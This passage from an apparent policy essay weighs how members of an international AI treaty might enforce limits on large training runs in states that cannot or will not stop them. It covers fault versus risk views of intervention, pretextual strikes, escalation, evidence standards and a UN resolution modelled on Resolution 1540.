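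The fault view and the risk view can lead to different responses when a host can't close the site and also refuses foreign help. Often the refusal itself puts the host at fault, because it blocks the only people who could stop the run. The hardest case is a government with a good reason to refuse, for instance because the troops on offer belong to a neighbour that has invaded before. It could reasonably ask for a team from another country. If no other team could arrive in time, someone who holds the risk view would send the neighbour's troops, while someone who holds the fault view would let the run continue.

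If the danger is grave and the evidence is good, the risk view seems right about this last case, but only for action confined to the machines. The fault view should still govern action against the host itself, such as broad sanctions or attacks on its army. If the danger is doubtful, as with a training run slightly above the limit, nobody should enter the host's territory without its consent.

### Pretext, escalation and weak evidence

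A powerful state could use a supposed AI site as an excuse to attack a country it disliked. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Article XII bans regime change and annexation, and Article XI lets any member complain about the misuse of Protective Actions. But the acting state judges its own evidence before it acts. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, and it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The earlier draft required the Council to report its reviews to a conference of all members, but the later draft drops this check.

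Members could reduce this danger by having technical experts from several uninvolved states examine the evidence before anyone used force, with a deadline of perhaps two days. Inspectors could also search the ruins afterward, since a thousand AI chips and their cooling equipment leave recognizable debris. A government that expected such a search would have more reason to make sure it had the right target.

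The risk of escalation is harder to answer. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, and even a successful strike may have to be repeated. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, after the strikes of June 2025. Fear of escalation would also make enforcement unequal. Few governments would dare to bomb a warehouse outside Moscow, however complicit the Kremlin was, but many could bomb one in Karen State, so the hosts least to blame would be the most exposed to force. This inequality is a reason to require consent wherever a host government is willing to give it, and to use covert sabotage before missiles, though sabotage over the internet will fail if the cluster is offline.

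A state that wants to disable the machines must show what is in the building. To punish the host government, it must also show what officials knew and whether they could have acted. The objection from weak evidence conflates these two questions. Power use, shipping records and a defector's account might settle the first within days but leave the second open for years. Weak evidence of complicity is therefore a reason not to sanction the government, but it need not delay a raid. The more damage a response would do, the stronger the proof of what is in the building should be. A strike that could kill a night watchman needs stronger proof than a freeze on the developer's bank account, which is easy to reverse if the suspicion proves wrong.

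### Help on the model of Resolution 1540

The Security Council has already dealt with private groups, weak states and dangerous technology in one decision. It passed Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. The resolution binds every UN member, whatever treaties it has joined. It forbids states to support private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to outlaw such efforts and to control sensitive materials and exports. It also invites states to help others that need assistance in complying, and a committee passes requests for help to governments that might meet them. The resolution does not authorize force.

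A similar resolution on AI could require every country to outlaw training above the limit, register large clusters and monitor chips crossing its borders. This would largely solve the problem of countries outside the agreement. The United States and China would presumably vote for it if they led the coalition, though Russia, Britain or France could still veto it.

Useful help for an incapable host would be fairly ordinary: customs officers who can recognize an AI server, meters that show unusual loads on the grid, and a small national police unit that does not answer to provincial governors. Scher and colleagues point to a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, and a similar centre could do the same for AI engineers. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate over joining because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies, so the richer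 members would have to pay for most of this help.

Assistance under Resolution 1540 depends on voluntary offers. Police training takes far longer than an AI training run, so the help would have to arrive before there was a site to raid. Governments could also take the money and protect the group anyway, as Pakistan did with some of its militants. Donors could guard against this by paying for results that are hard to fake, such as chips handed over or owners convicted.

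Article XII could also temporarily exempt a host from sanctions if it reports a site and asks for help. This would give weak governments a reason to report sites early. The exemption should end if the government stalls on something it could do in a day, such as giving a foreign team permission to enter.
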